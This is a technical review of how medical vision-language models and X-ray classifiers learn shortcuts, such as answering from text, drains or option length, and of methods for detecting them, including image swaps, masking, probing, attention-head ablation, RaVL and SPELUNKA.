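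The accuracy gain is also uncertain. A follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), reports that neither reinforcement-learning model was significantly more accurate than the base model. The fall in image sensitivity looks more reliable. It was 8.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, assuming the two sets of 400 answers are independent. The safer conclusion is that this training reduced the model's response to the image without much improving its accuracy.

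On PathVQA, the text-trained model got 65% of the questions right with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones, giving it a negative visual reliance score. Zafar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the correct image disrupted what the model had learned from text. But with only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the difference could easily be chance. None of the three models did measurably better on PathVQA with the right microscope image than with a random one.

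Zafar and colleagues also emphasise that the text-trained model kept 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy with grey images (51% against 63%). The base model kept the same share (44% against 54%), so this result reflects the benchmark more than the training.

The follow-up adds a test with no image. The image-trained model scored 54.8% without images and 58.8% with them, while the base model scored 34.5% and 56.5%. Part of the gap between the models without images may come from how they handle a missing image, because their scores were much closer with grey images, at 46.3% and 43.5%. The follow-up reports the same shuffled-image accuracies as the earlier paper, but it describes the images as cut into patches and rearranged, while the earlier paper describes them as exchanged for others. The follow-up also reverses the definition of image sensitivity, so that a lower value is better.

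The models' descriptions of an image did not indicate whether their answers depended on it. Zafar and colleagues used a program to detect statements about the image that went beyond the question, and found them in 68% to 74% of responses. When a response included such a statement, the answer stayed the same with a shuffled image 54.5% of the time for the base model and 60.9% for the image-trained model.

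### How a reward for correct answers can teach a model to ignore the image

Suppose a model sometimes answers from the text and sometimes from the image. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that it bases on the text, $t$ the probability that such a response is correct, and $v$ the probability that a response based on the image is correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

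$$J(\pi)=\pi t+(1-\pi)v,\qquad \frac{dJ}{d\pi}=t-v.$$

Training increases $\pi$ whenever $t$ is larger than $v$. Suppose the right answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is "no" for 80% of the training images, and the model is right only 70% of the time when it uses the image, because its encoder represents the edge of the lung poorly. Always answering "no" then gets more reward on average than trying to read the X-ray.

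The method that produced both reinforcement-learning models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can then make the habit hard to unlearn. GRPO scores each of the model's responses to a question against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Early in training, some of the responses to an X-ray with a pneumothorax will be "yes", and these earn a positive score. But such X-rays are the minority, and over the whole training set the updates favour "no". Once the model answers "no" almost every time, all the responses to a question tend to earn the same reward. They are all right about the patients without a pneumothorax and all wrong about the patients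 with one. In both cases $r_i-\bar r$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from the cases that could have taught it to use the image.

Nothing in this process penalises an irrelevant description. If the model describes the lung's edge and then gives a correct answer that it inferred from the question's wording, the update makes the whole response more probable, including the description.

The outcome depends on the questions. When the image is a better guide than the text ($v$ is larger than $t$), the same reward teaches the model to use the image more. In PMC-VQA, the text seems to have been quite useful. After training on questions from that source, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with real images and from 29% to 48% with grey ones, so it had learned a good deal that it could apply without the image. In their follow-up, Zafar and colleagues add a bonus to the reward when the model's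 answer changes after the image is swapped for a similar one with a different correct answer.

### Chest X-ray models compared with a model that has no image

Reinforcement learning is only one way a model can acquire a text-side shortcut. The chest X-ray audit, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with different training histories on 2,548 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports. Five were VLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image-only classifier.

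The better of the two language models, a medical one, got 55.3% of the questions right. It scored higher than two of the VLMs and 13.5 points below the best one. On 452 questions about findings that were all present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always said "yes". It declined to answer 251 of the 696 questions about sentences from reports and asked for the image instead. The 55.3% excludes these questions, and counting them as errors lowers the score to 49.8%.

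The auditors then selected the 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and accuracy on "no" cases, which is 50% for any program that always gives the same answer. The language model scored 53.0% and the best VLM 63.4%, so the best VLM got some useful information from the X-ray, but not much.

To see how each system used the X-ray, the auditors replaced it with another patient's. Sometimes the new X-ray had the same label for the finding in question and sometimes the opposite one. This avoids the main problem with random shuffling, since a good reader's answer should change after an opposite-label swap. The VLMs fell into three groups:

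- LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever the image.
- Mistral-Small-4-119B, by far the largest system tested, sometimes changed its answer, but the changes did not follow the label.
- The other three used the image, yet kept about half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap, when those answers had become wrong.

Not all of the unchanged answers in the last group come from text-side shortcuts. A model may have used the image but failed to detect that the finding was gone, or it may have relied on a drain that appears in both X-rays. The changed answers are also ambiguous because the auditors matched the replacement X-rays only by label, so a model may have responded to devices that tend to accompany the finding. An opposite-label swap can show that a model uses the image, but finding out which part matters requires other tests, such as covering part of the image.

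A June 2026 version of the audit made stronger claims. It covered nine systems, put a text-only model within 5.7 points of the best VLM, and reported that a text-only model was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist. The results in the revised version don't support the comparison with a radiologist. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On a separate set of 80 harder cases, the text-only model scored 83.8%, higher than all three radiologists tested. But every patient in that set had the finding, so a model could score well by usually answering "yes".

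### Cues in exam questions

The options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal the answer. An exam writer may phrase the correct option more carefully, making it longer or more specific than the others. Wrong options often contain words such as "always" or "never". In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks, including image challenges from two medical journals. They then removed parts of the input and measured the average accuracy of 13 open-model configurations.

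| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Taking away the image cost the models less than nine points, and taking away the question cost them more than twice as much.

To test particular cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make small edits to the options without changing the correct answer or the medical content. On 306 questions where the correct option was conspicuously long, evening out the lengths lowered accuracy by 6.58 points. Removing absolute words such as "never" from the wrong options lowered it by 3.50 points. In other questions, only the correct option named a location, direction or similar detail, and removing this difference lowered accuracy by 4.77 points.

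Editing a question can also make it harder in other ways. In the length experiment, the models chose the edited wrong option 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only confused the models, their choices should have spread more evenly. The extra wording may still have made the edited option more medically plausible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

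These effects are real but too small to explain an accuracy of 54% without images. Much of the rest probably comes from medical content in the question. A patient's age, symptoms and history can make one diagnosis much more likely even without the scan.

Wang and colleagues also assembled MedQA-MM, a subset of 1,000 questions, by repairing or discarding questions that models could answer by shortcuts. Accuracy on this subset was 5.21% with only the question and options, and 26.59% when the image was added. The first figure is well below the 20% expected from random guessing on a five-option question. The models may have refused to answer without an image, or the selection may have favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. In the second case, models would lose marks for using the text, even sensibly. In a sample of 70 errors on such questions, the largest category was faults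 in the question or its data, with 29 errors, so a low score on MedQA-MM doesn't only reflect poor vision.

### Misleading notes and earlier X-rays

The text that accompanies a hospital X-ray is usually informative, but a note may belong to another patient or a draft report may contain an error. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested what happens when such material contradicts the image. A radiologist prepared 240 cases from MIMIC-CXR, each with a finding $X$ that the current X-ray shows and a plausible but wrong alternative $Y$. Ten VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose among 12 possible findings, first using the X-ray alone and then with additional context that was either reliable or pointed to $Y$.

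For each model, let $I$ be the set of cases that it got right from the X-ray alone, and let $\hat p_{i,c}$ be its answer to case $i$ with context $c$. Lee and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{Switch-to-wrong rate}=\frac{\#\{i\in I:\hat p_{i,c}\neq X_i\}}{|I|}$$

$$\text{Context-aligned error rate}=\frac{\#\{i\in I:\hat p_{i,c}=Y_i\}}{\#\{i\in I:\hat p_{i,c}\neq X_i\}}$$

The switch-to-wrong rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones. The context-aligned error rate is the share of these new errors that match the misleading suggestion.

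| Added context | Switched to wrong, reliable context | Switched to wrong, misleading context | Misleading context: errors that match $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow drawn on the X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

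Misleading notes had by far the strongest effect, and most of the resulting errors repeated the note. Misleading images also changed many answers, but the new answers were scattered. Pooled across models, 74.6% of the errors after misleading notes matched $Y$, compared with 17.6% after misleading images. The share was higher after misleading notes in all ten models.

Models abandoned 45.6% of their correct answers when given a misleading reason for the X-ray, but they also abandoned nearly a third when given the genuine reason (reliable context). The misleading content therefore accounts for only about 14 points of the 45.6%. Many of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models got between 8.3% and 35.8% right from the X-ray alone, and guessing among 12 findings would give 8.3%.

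This weak performance also complicates the comparison of text with images. A model that can't recognise a finding in the current X-ray is unlikely to recognise it in an earlier one. An earlier X-ray that shows $Y$ may therefore mislead the model less than a note that states $Y$ in words, simply because the model can't recognise $Y$ in the image. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the models could identify $Y$ when shown the misleading images alone. They also required an immediate answer, with no option to abstain. In a small trial with GPT-5.5, a prompt that warned of possible conflicts reduced the switching.

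### Questions that the text can properly answer

A model may often be right to answer from text. Some questions in medical benchmarks don't need an image, so giving the same answer when the image is changed or removed is not a fault. Radiologists also rely on clinical context, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that it makes them more accurate. Wang and colleagues agree that no type of cue is invalid in itself. For example, a patient's age may be essential to one question but give away the answer to another.

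The objection weakens any conclusion drawn from a single figure such as 54% accuracy without images, because that figure mixes legitimate medical inference with guesses based on option length. It doesn't apply to the audit's 1,400 questions in which patients with and without a finding come with exactly the same text. On these questions, the text-only language model was at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 49.5%, and the three VLMs that used the image scored at least nine points higher. LLaVA-Med-7B's constant "yes" therefore can't be defended as medical inference from the text.

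The objection is stronger than it first appears when the context conflicts with the image. On average, the models in MC-CXR were right in 23.7% of cases from the X-ray alone, 66.2% with a reliable note and 9.3% with a misleading one. By these averages, a model would do better with the notes than without them as long as more than about a quarter of the notes were reliable. The share of reliable notes in hospitals is surely higher than that, so a model that reads X-rays this poorly is more accurate when it relies on the notes.

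A hospital that asks a model to check a preliminary note wants a second opinion based on the X-ray. A model that defers to the note will usually repeat its errors. The model's overall accuracy may still look respectable because most notes are right, but its agreement gives the doctor almost no new information.

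## Tests that show which cue a model relies on

Measures such as the visual reliance score compare a model's answers when it is given the right X-ray and when it is given the wrong one. They can show that the answers depend on the image, but the two X-rays may differ in the lungs, any drains and the scanner all at once. A tester has to separate these differences to find out which ones affect the answers.

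| Test | What the tester does | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Group comparison | Compares accuracy on images with and without the cue | The model performs differently on the two groups |
| Image intervention | Covers, removes or adds one feature and repeats the question | The answer depends on that change to the image |
| Probing | Trains a small classifier to predict the cue from the model's activations | The model encodes the cue |
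| Internal intervention | Switches off part of the network or changes what it encodes | The answer depends on that part or that information |

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its answer. Only the interventions directly test whether changing the cue would change the answer. All four tests start from a cue that somebody already suspects, so finding unsuspected cues is a separate problem.

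### Comparing groups

A group comparison needs only the model's answers and a record of which images contain the cue. That record is usually missing for chest drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* provides drain labels from non-experts for some of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) images in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Researchers can use these labels to compare a model's sensitivity to pneumothorax with and without a drain. The labels don't cover patients without a pneumothorax, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a drain alone causes a false alarm.

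A gap between the groups may also have other causes, such as larger collapses in the patients with drains. Palepu and Beam moved their added symbols from the diseased test images to the healthy ones, so differences between patients could not explain the change in AUC. Adding a cue is an intervention, though. They had also added the symbols to the training data, so their result shows what such a model can learn. Existing models may have learned something else from real hospital data.

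### Covering part of an X-ray

A VLM that writes radiology reports makes several claims about each image, and any one of them could rest on a shortcut. The usual scores for such reports measure how closely the wording matches a radiologist's report or how much of the clinical content is correct overall. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, built a benchmark that tests the claims one disease at a time. They started from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, two collections with boxes that mark where findings appear, and labelled each box with the finding it contains. Take an X-ray that shows fluid around the left lung and an enlarged heart:

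1. The model writes a report on the original image and mentions both findings.
2. The tester covers the fluid and asks for a new report. If the model still reports fluid, Ruffini and colleagues call this a direct shortcut, because the finding has persisted without its visual evidence.
3. The tester uncovers the fluid and covers the heart. If the model now fails to report the fluid, which is still in plain view, they call this a contextual shortcut.

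How often models took shortcuts varied substantially across the eight VLMs tested and between the two collections. The models with the best report scores were not necessarily those whose findings depended most on the correct region, so a hospital can't use report quality in place of this test.

Both results have more than one possible explanation. A model may keep reporting fluid because its reports usually mention fluid (a text-side shortcut) or because a drain is still visible (a visual shortcut). It may also have detected real evidence outside the box, since a large collection of fluid can push the heart to one side. The contextual result is even harder to interpret because heart failure causes both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so a radiologist who can't see the heart might also become less certain about a faint effusion. The benchmark may therefore count some sensible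 uses of context as shortcuts.

Covering a region also creates an image unlike any real X-ray, and the model may respond to the black rectangle instead of the missing evidence. The audit *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* controls for this by comparing copies of the same image. In one copy, the covered region is the one a radiologist has marked. In the others, it is a region of the same size in a corner or at a matching anatomical position. If the answer changes only when the marked region is covered, the model probably relied on what that region shows. In this audit, models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in other correct answers, so a model's confidence can't replace the test.

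The auditors made a similar correction when they swapped whole X-rays. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label and 23.9% when it had the same label. The difference, 29.6 percentage points, is a better estimate of how far its answers follow the label than the first figure alone. For Mistral-Small-4-119B the two figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

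Even this difference may partly reflect other cues, because the auditors had not matched the X-rays by view, the direction in which the beam passes through the chest. For the four systems that used the image, the difference ranged from 22.7 to 41.8 points on all the questions and from 16.1 to 33.5 points on the 680 questions where the view stayed the same. Some of the drop may come from the change in questions, but part of the apparent response to disease could have been a response to the view.

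Tests that add something to an image also need a control, because in experiments by Lee and colleagues, even an arrow pointing at the correct finding disrupted many correct answers.

### Classifying X-rays without lungs

Instead of covering a single finding, a tester can cover everything that should matter. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest and five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lung). They prepared five versions of the images:

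- the full image
- the image without the lungs, cut out along their outline
- the image without the lungs, cut out as a rectangle
- only the lungs, cut along their outline
- only the lungs, within a rectangle

They trained a separate network on each version, using an ordinary image classifier and not a VLM, and tested each network on all five.

Networks trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle containing the lungs removed did surprisingly well. Their lowest AUC for any of the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the view of the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia. The area outside the lungs therefore contains information about the diagnosis beyond birth year, sex and view. However, a network trained on full images might not use that information.

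Sourget and colleagues tested a network trained on full images. For every condition, it did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. When given only the lungs, cut along their outline, it had an AUC near or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and one other condition.

Some of this can be explained without shortcuts. Effusions lie in the space around the lung, which a tight outline may exclude, and the heart lies between the lungs. A network can also fail on a cut-out lung because it wasn't trained on any. But evidence at the edge of the lung can't explain what happened when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the covered area step by step. For most conditions, the largest drop in AUC came only when the mask covered most of the image, and pneumonia remained detectable above chance until the whole image was covered.

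Sourget and colleagues' second experiment, on glaucoma, shows a different problem with masks. Clinicians diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. On 1,345 photographs, networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the cut, while a network trained and tested on only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, as one would expect without a shortcut. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the photographs of one class only, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.00. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but the network was evidently sensitive to it. A mask that follows an organ's outline removes what is inside or outside the line but leaves the organ's size and shape as a cue.

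### Reading a cue from the activations

Probing leaves the input unchanged, so it avoids unnatural images. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect effusions in chest X-rays and froze it. They then trained a linear predictor to estimate the patient's age from the last layer before the network's output. Its estimates were wrong by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained on age from the start. The effusion network had therefore encoded some information about age without being trained to.

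Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, collected 20 detection methods, many of them forms of probing, in a single software package. If $E$ is a model's embedding of an image, $Y$ the diagnosis and $A$ an attribute such as the patient's sex, they look for cases where

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, so the condition is that the embedding contains information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis already reveals.

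The individual methods are not very dependable. When Cajas and colleagues generated artificial embeddings in which the groups did not differ, three of the methods still reported a shortcut every time. The researchers therefore count how many methods agree. When they required at least seven of the 12 methods used on the artificial data to agree, the false alarms disappeared, but the test became less sensitive. A weak but real difference between the groups triggered only five methods, including the three that had reported a shortcut when there was no difference.

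Cajas and colleagues used 13 methods on real X-rays. Across seven image encoders tested on CheXpert, between six and eight methods detected the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was between three and five out of ten. On MIMIC-CXR, no more than six of the 13 methods detected any one attribute. Within each encoder, exactly the same methods detected age and race, even though the two attributes divide patients very differently. Cajas and colleagues put this down to the yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences in strength.

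All of these results are about encoding. A person's sex is often visible in a chest X-ray, so a good encoder probably contains some trace of it. Under the package's definition, such a trace counts as evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show that any diagnosis depends on the patient's sex.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes a cue

Brown and colleagues devised a test of whether encoded information matters. They gave their network two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, that used the same image features. During training, they multiplied the learning signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the shared features encode age more strongly, while a negative one reversed the signal and removed information about age. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, producing 125 networks that differed in how much they encoded age.

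They also needed a measure of unequal performance. For patients with an effusion, they fitted a logistic curve to the probability of a correct detection as a function of age, and for patients without one, they did the same for false alarms. If the slopes of the two curves are $b_1$ and $b_0$, the performance gap is

$$s=\frac{|b_1|+|b_0|}{2}.$$

A gap of zero means error rates don't change with age. A gap of $s$ changes performance by a factor of roughly $e^{s\Delta a}$ over $\Delta a$ years, so a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade.

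If a network uses age as a shortcut, its performance gap between age groups should shrink as it encodes less about age. Brown and colleagues tested this on the original data and on two subsets, one with the age difference between sick and healthy patients removed and one with it enlarged. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the performance gap. A negative value means that networks that encoded less about age tended to have smaller gaps.

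| Training data | Age difference, with and without effusion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |

The test worked as it should, distinguishing networks that a probe would have scored the same. How strongly a network encoded age did not by itself predict the gap. Among networks that could predict age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average gap of 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, and those trained on biased data had one of 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

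Group comparisons can suggest a shortcut that a more direct test doesn't confirm. In a study of a skin model, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients. The model encoded age strongly, and its performance gap for acne was between 0.058 and 0.076. But changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on the gap ($\rho=-0.177$, $p=0.07$). Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or having less reliable labels. A weak shortcut remains possible, since the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

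In another experiment, on enlarged hearts, networks that encoded race more strongly did have a larger gap between Black and White patients. Some of the networks with a smaller gap were as accurate as the original, so removing the shortcut there had no obvious downside. For effusion, however, networks that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer but also less accurate. Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, so it is difficult to remove the shortcut without also removing useful evidence.

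The main drawback is that the tester has to train a whole family of networks. The result applies to a training procedure rather than a finished model, so a hospital that has bought a VLM can't use this method on it. The method also needs a label for the attribute, and it shows whether a shortcut is present but not how large it is.

### Switching off parts of a network

A tester can change a trained network's activations directly. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout do this by removing or randomly sampling image tokens before they reach the language model of a report-writing VLM. This avoids putting a black rectangle in the image. But by then the encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the image, so removing the tokens at a drain's position may not remove all information about the drain.

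Other work examines attention heads. Many VLMs encode images with a vision transformer, a network that divides each image into patches. Each of its attention heads assigns the patches weights that add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each patch. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads of a standard vision transformer on 200 chest X-rays from COVID-19 research. One head stood out because, on an X-ray with text in the top left corner, it gave 34.6% of its weight to a single patch containing the text, 68 times what it would give if it weighted all patches equally.

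The head's average attention to the top left corner was more than twice its average attention to the centre in 123 of the 200 images (62%). On 200 images from ChestX-ray14, the share was 79%. Two other vision transformers had heads that behaved similarly.

They then removed the text to see whether it was the cause. Covering it with a grey patch did not work well because the patch itself attracted the head's attention, so they repeated the experiment with software that fills the area with texture from the surrounding image. Attention to the lungs then rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 affected images and stayed the same in the others, which shows that the text was responsible for where this head attended.

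The next step was to switch off the head in a classifier that other researchers had fine-tuned to recognise chest conditions. If the classifier relied on the text through this head, its predictions should have changed mostly on the affected images. They changed on 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Neither difference between the affected images and the rest was significant.

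Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the text redundantly in other heads, and that inspecting a network's components reveals shortcuts that output tests miss. The results fit a simpler explanation just as well, that the head responds to the text but the diagnosis hardly depends on it. The experiment with filled-in texture measured attention, not diagnoses. One could decide between the explanations by removing the text from the image and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

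The origin of the head is another reason for caution. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found it in a network trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays, so the head can't have learned a link between hospital text and disease. It probably responds to small areas of high contrast in general. After they fine-tuned the whole network, 121 of the 123 images still showed the pattern. A classifier could come to rely on this tendency where the text predicts a disease, but showing that would need separate evidence.

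This result also shows why pictures of a model's attention can mislead. A map of this head would show a bright spot on the text and almost nothing on the lungs, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the classifier was using the text. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most for an answer, can lead to the same mistake. Muhumuza and Kalenzi cite a comparison in which explanation methods disagreed substantially on medical vision transformers. Some methods, including the one Sourget and colleagues used, cover small areas of the image and record how the output changes. These are closer to a real intervention, but they have the same problem with unnatural images.

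### Searching for cues nobody suspected

RaVL is an automatic search for matching models such as CLIP. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RaVL*, designed it for models that developers have fine-tuned on a narrower set of images and texts. It needs a test set with correct labels, but no labels for the cues:

1. It classifies every image with the model and records the errors.
2. It divides each image into regions, for example quadrants, and uses the model's encoder to compute an embedding for each region.
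3. It groups similar regions into clusters. One cluster might contain drains and another might contain ribs.
4. It checks whether the cluster seems to cause errors. For the images that contain the cluster and that the model got wrong, it finds the region most similar to the wrong label. The influence score is the share of these images in which that region belongs to the cluster. RaVL considers only classes on which the model does worse when the cluster is present, and it discards clusters with a score below 0.25.
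5. It ranks the remaining clusters by how much their presence changes accuracy.

For the last step, let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the model's accuracy on the $n_{\text{in}}$ images of class $y$ that contain cluster $c$, and $p_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy on the $n_{\text{out}}$ images of that class that don't. The performance gap is

$$G_c^y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}),$$

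and RaVL adds up its absolute values over the classes. The fraction gives less weight to clusters that appear in almost all or almost none of the images.

Suppose that 120 of 200 pneumothorax images contain a drain, and that the model classifies 90% of those and 50% of the other 80 correctly. The gap for this class is $0.8\times0.4=0.32$. Suppose also that 40 of 200 images without a pneumothorax contain a drain, and that the model classifies 50% of those and 90% of the other 160 correctly. The gap is then $0.4\times(-0.4)=-0.16$, and the total score is 0.48. If the drain is the region most similar to "pneumothorax" in 15 of the 20 false alarms with a drain, the influence score is 0.75, and the cluster stays on the list.

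Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models in which they had planted spurious correlations. Some correlations paired a red rectangle with a particular digit or item of clothing, and others paired two kinds of object in photographs. RaVL's precision among the top ten results was 61.8%. They describe this as a 191% improvement on the closest alternative, which was a random ranking, at 21.2%. The four existing methods scored between 17.1% and 20.1%. In the 168 cases with the strongest learned correlations, RaVL reached 91.1% and the best alternative reached 42.0%.

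The influence score and the weighting fraction both contributed to RaVL's precision. On photographs, with one CLIP model, precision was 46.0% with both, 40.9% without the influence score, and 21.2% without either.

RaVL also has a correction step. Once it has found a suspicious cluster, the developers fine-tune the model again with a region-level loss function that encourages the model to use the relevant regions and disregard the link between the flagged feature and the label. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 8.2%. The correction can address only cues that the search has found. The numerical tests used digits, clothes and everyday photographs, and Varma and colleagues offer qualitative evidence for medical models.

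RaVL finds nothing if the test set contains no errors caused by the cue. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the test set has a drain and no healthy patient does, relying on the drain produces only right answers. RaVL also needs a classification task with known answers, and many uses of VLMs have none. For example, an image search for "a good person" has no correct result to compare the model's choices against.

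SPELUNKA removes the need for a fixed task. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, start with a collection of images of one kind, such as faces. A second model writes a caption for each image, a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering algorithm merges those that mean the same thing. The model under test then ranks all the images by how well they match a query. For each item $e$, SPELUNKA compares the share of captions that mention it among the $k$ highest-ranked images with the share in the whole collection:

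$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top-}k}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

The test reports an item if the difference is statistically significant. When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "good", one model ranked smiling faces disproportionately high.

The captions will contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioning model mentions an item in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. The expected share of captions that mention it is then $\beta+(\alpha-\beta)p$, where $p$ is the true share of images. Subtracting one such expression from the other removes the first $\beta$:

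$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{observed}}]=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

If a captioner mentions drains in 60% of the X-rays that have one and in 5% of the rest, a true difference of 40 points will appear as 22. The direction of the difference is right as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. However, the proof assumes that both rates are the same for the highest-ranked images as for the others. A captioner that is more likely to mention a drain when the patient looks very ill would violate this assumption and could produce a difference where there is none.

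Parent and colleagues repeated a search for "person" on a second set of faces to check whether their results reflected the model and not just the first set. In 14 of 15 cases, the item was over-represented in both sets or under-represented in both. But some of the effects nearly disappeared in the second set. For shirts, the difference fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

Parent and colleagues also tested how well the items found by SPELUNKA predict which images the model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 items, the average AUC was 0.93, higher than for adapted versions of RaVL and two other methods. With fewer items, the advantage was less consistent. For jewellery, SPELUNKA scored 0.56 with two items, while the best alternative scored 0.63. Any strong association with the query can raise the score, including a legitimate one. An X-ray version might show that images ranked high for "pneumothorax" often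 contain both a drain and a visible lung edge, and someone with medical knowledge would have to decide which is the shortcut. Parent and colleagues tested no medical images, and they warn that their method is no substitute for human judgement in high-stakes uses.

Janizek and colleagues found a medical shortcut with a related method, which ranks named visual concepts by their role in a model's answers. When they prompted a multimodal model to separate normal from abnormal X-rays in CheXpert, one of the top concepts was "wiring". The images that best matched it showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already considered the patient ill.

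Each search can find only cues it can represent. RaVL needs the cue to occupy a region of the image, and SPELUNKA needs a caption to mention it. Both could find a drain if the captioner can identify one, but they would miss the sharpness of an X-ray, because it affects the whole image and no ordinary caption would describe it. Zhang and colleagues could link sharpness to COVID-19 in COVIDx only because they already suspected it.

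## Prompting a model to name and ignore misleading cues

A hospital that has bought a VLM usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt. Asking the model to name and ignore misleading cues requires no labels for the cue and no access to the network's internals, so it would be the easiest correction to apply if it worked.

### Five conditions

Suppose a model has reported a pneumothorax because the X-ray shows a drain. For reflection to correct this, five things must be true:

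1. The model detects the drain.
2. It has learned that a drain is a treatment and not evidence that the lung is still collapsed.
3. It recognises that its own answer depended on the drain.
4. It works out the answer again without the drain, instead of finding new reasons for the old answer.
5. It has learned what a collapsed lung looks like, and its image encoder has preserved enough detail to show one.

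Prompting works only if all five conditions hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only $0.8^5\approx33\%$. The third condition matters only when a model reviews an answer it has already given, so a warning before the first answer doesn't depend on it. This is one reason to expect warnings to work better than reviews.

### Asking a model to explain its own errors

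Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SpuriVerse, tests shortcuts in everyday images. Yang and colleagues did not choose the cues in advance. They started from a model's errors and looked for the cues behind them:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then looked for errors caused by spurious correlations and named the features that might be responsible. This produced 1,717 suspected cases.
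3. Two members of the team reviewed the suspected cases and accepted 194, correcting the named features where necessary.
4. For each accepted case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator produced ten images from each description, and people checked them.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for every image. Yang and colleagues kept a case if at least one of these models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This left 124 cases.

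In one case, a person is walking with ski poles and the model answers that they are skiing. Each case in the benchmark includes the original image and the ten synthetic images with the cue.

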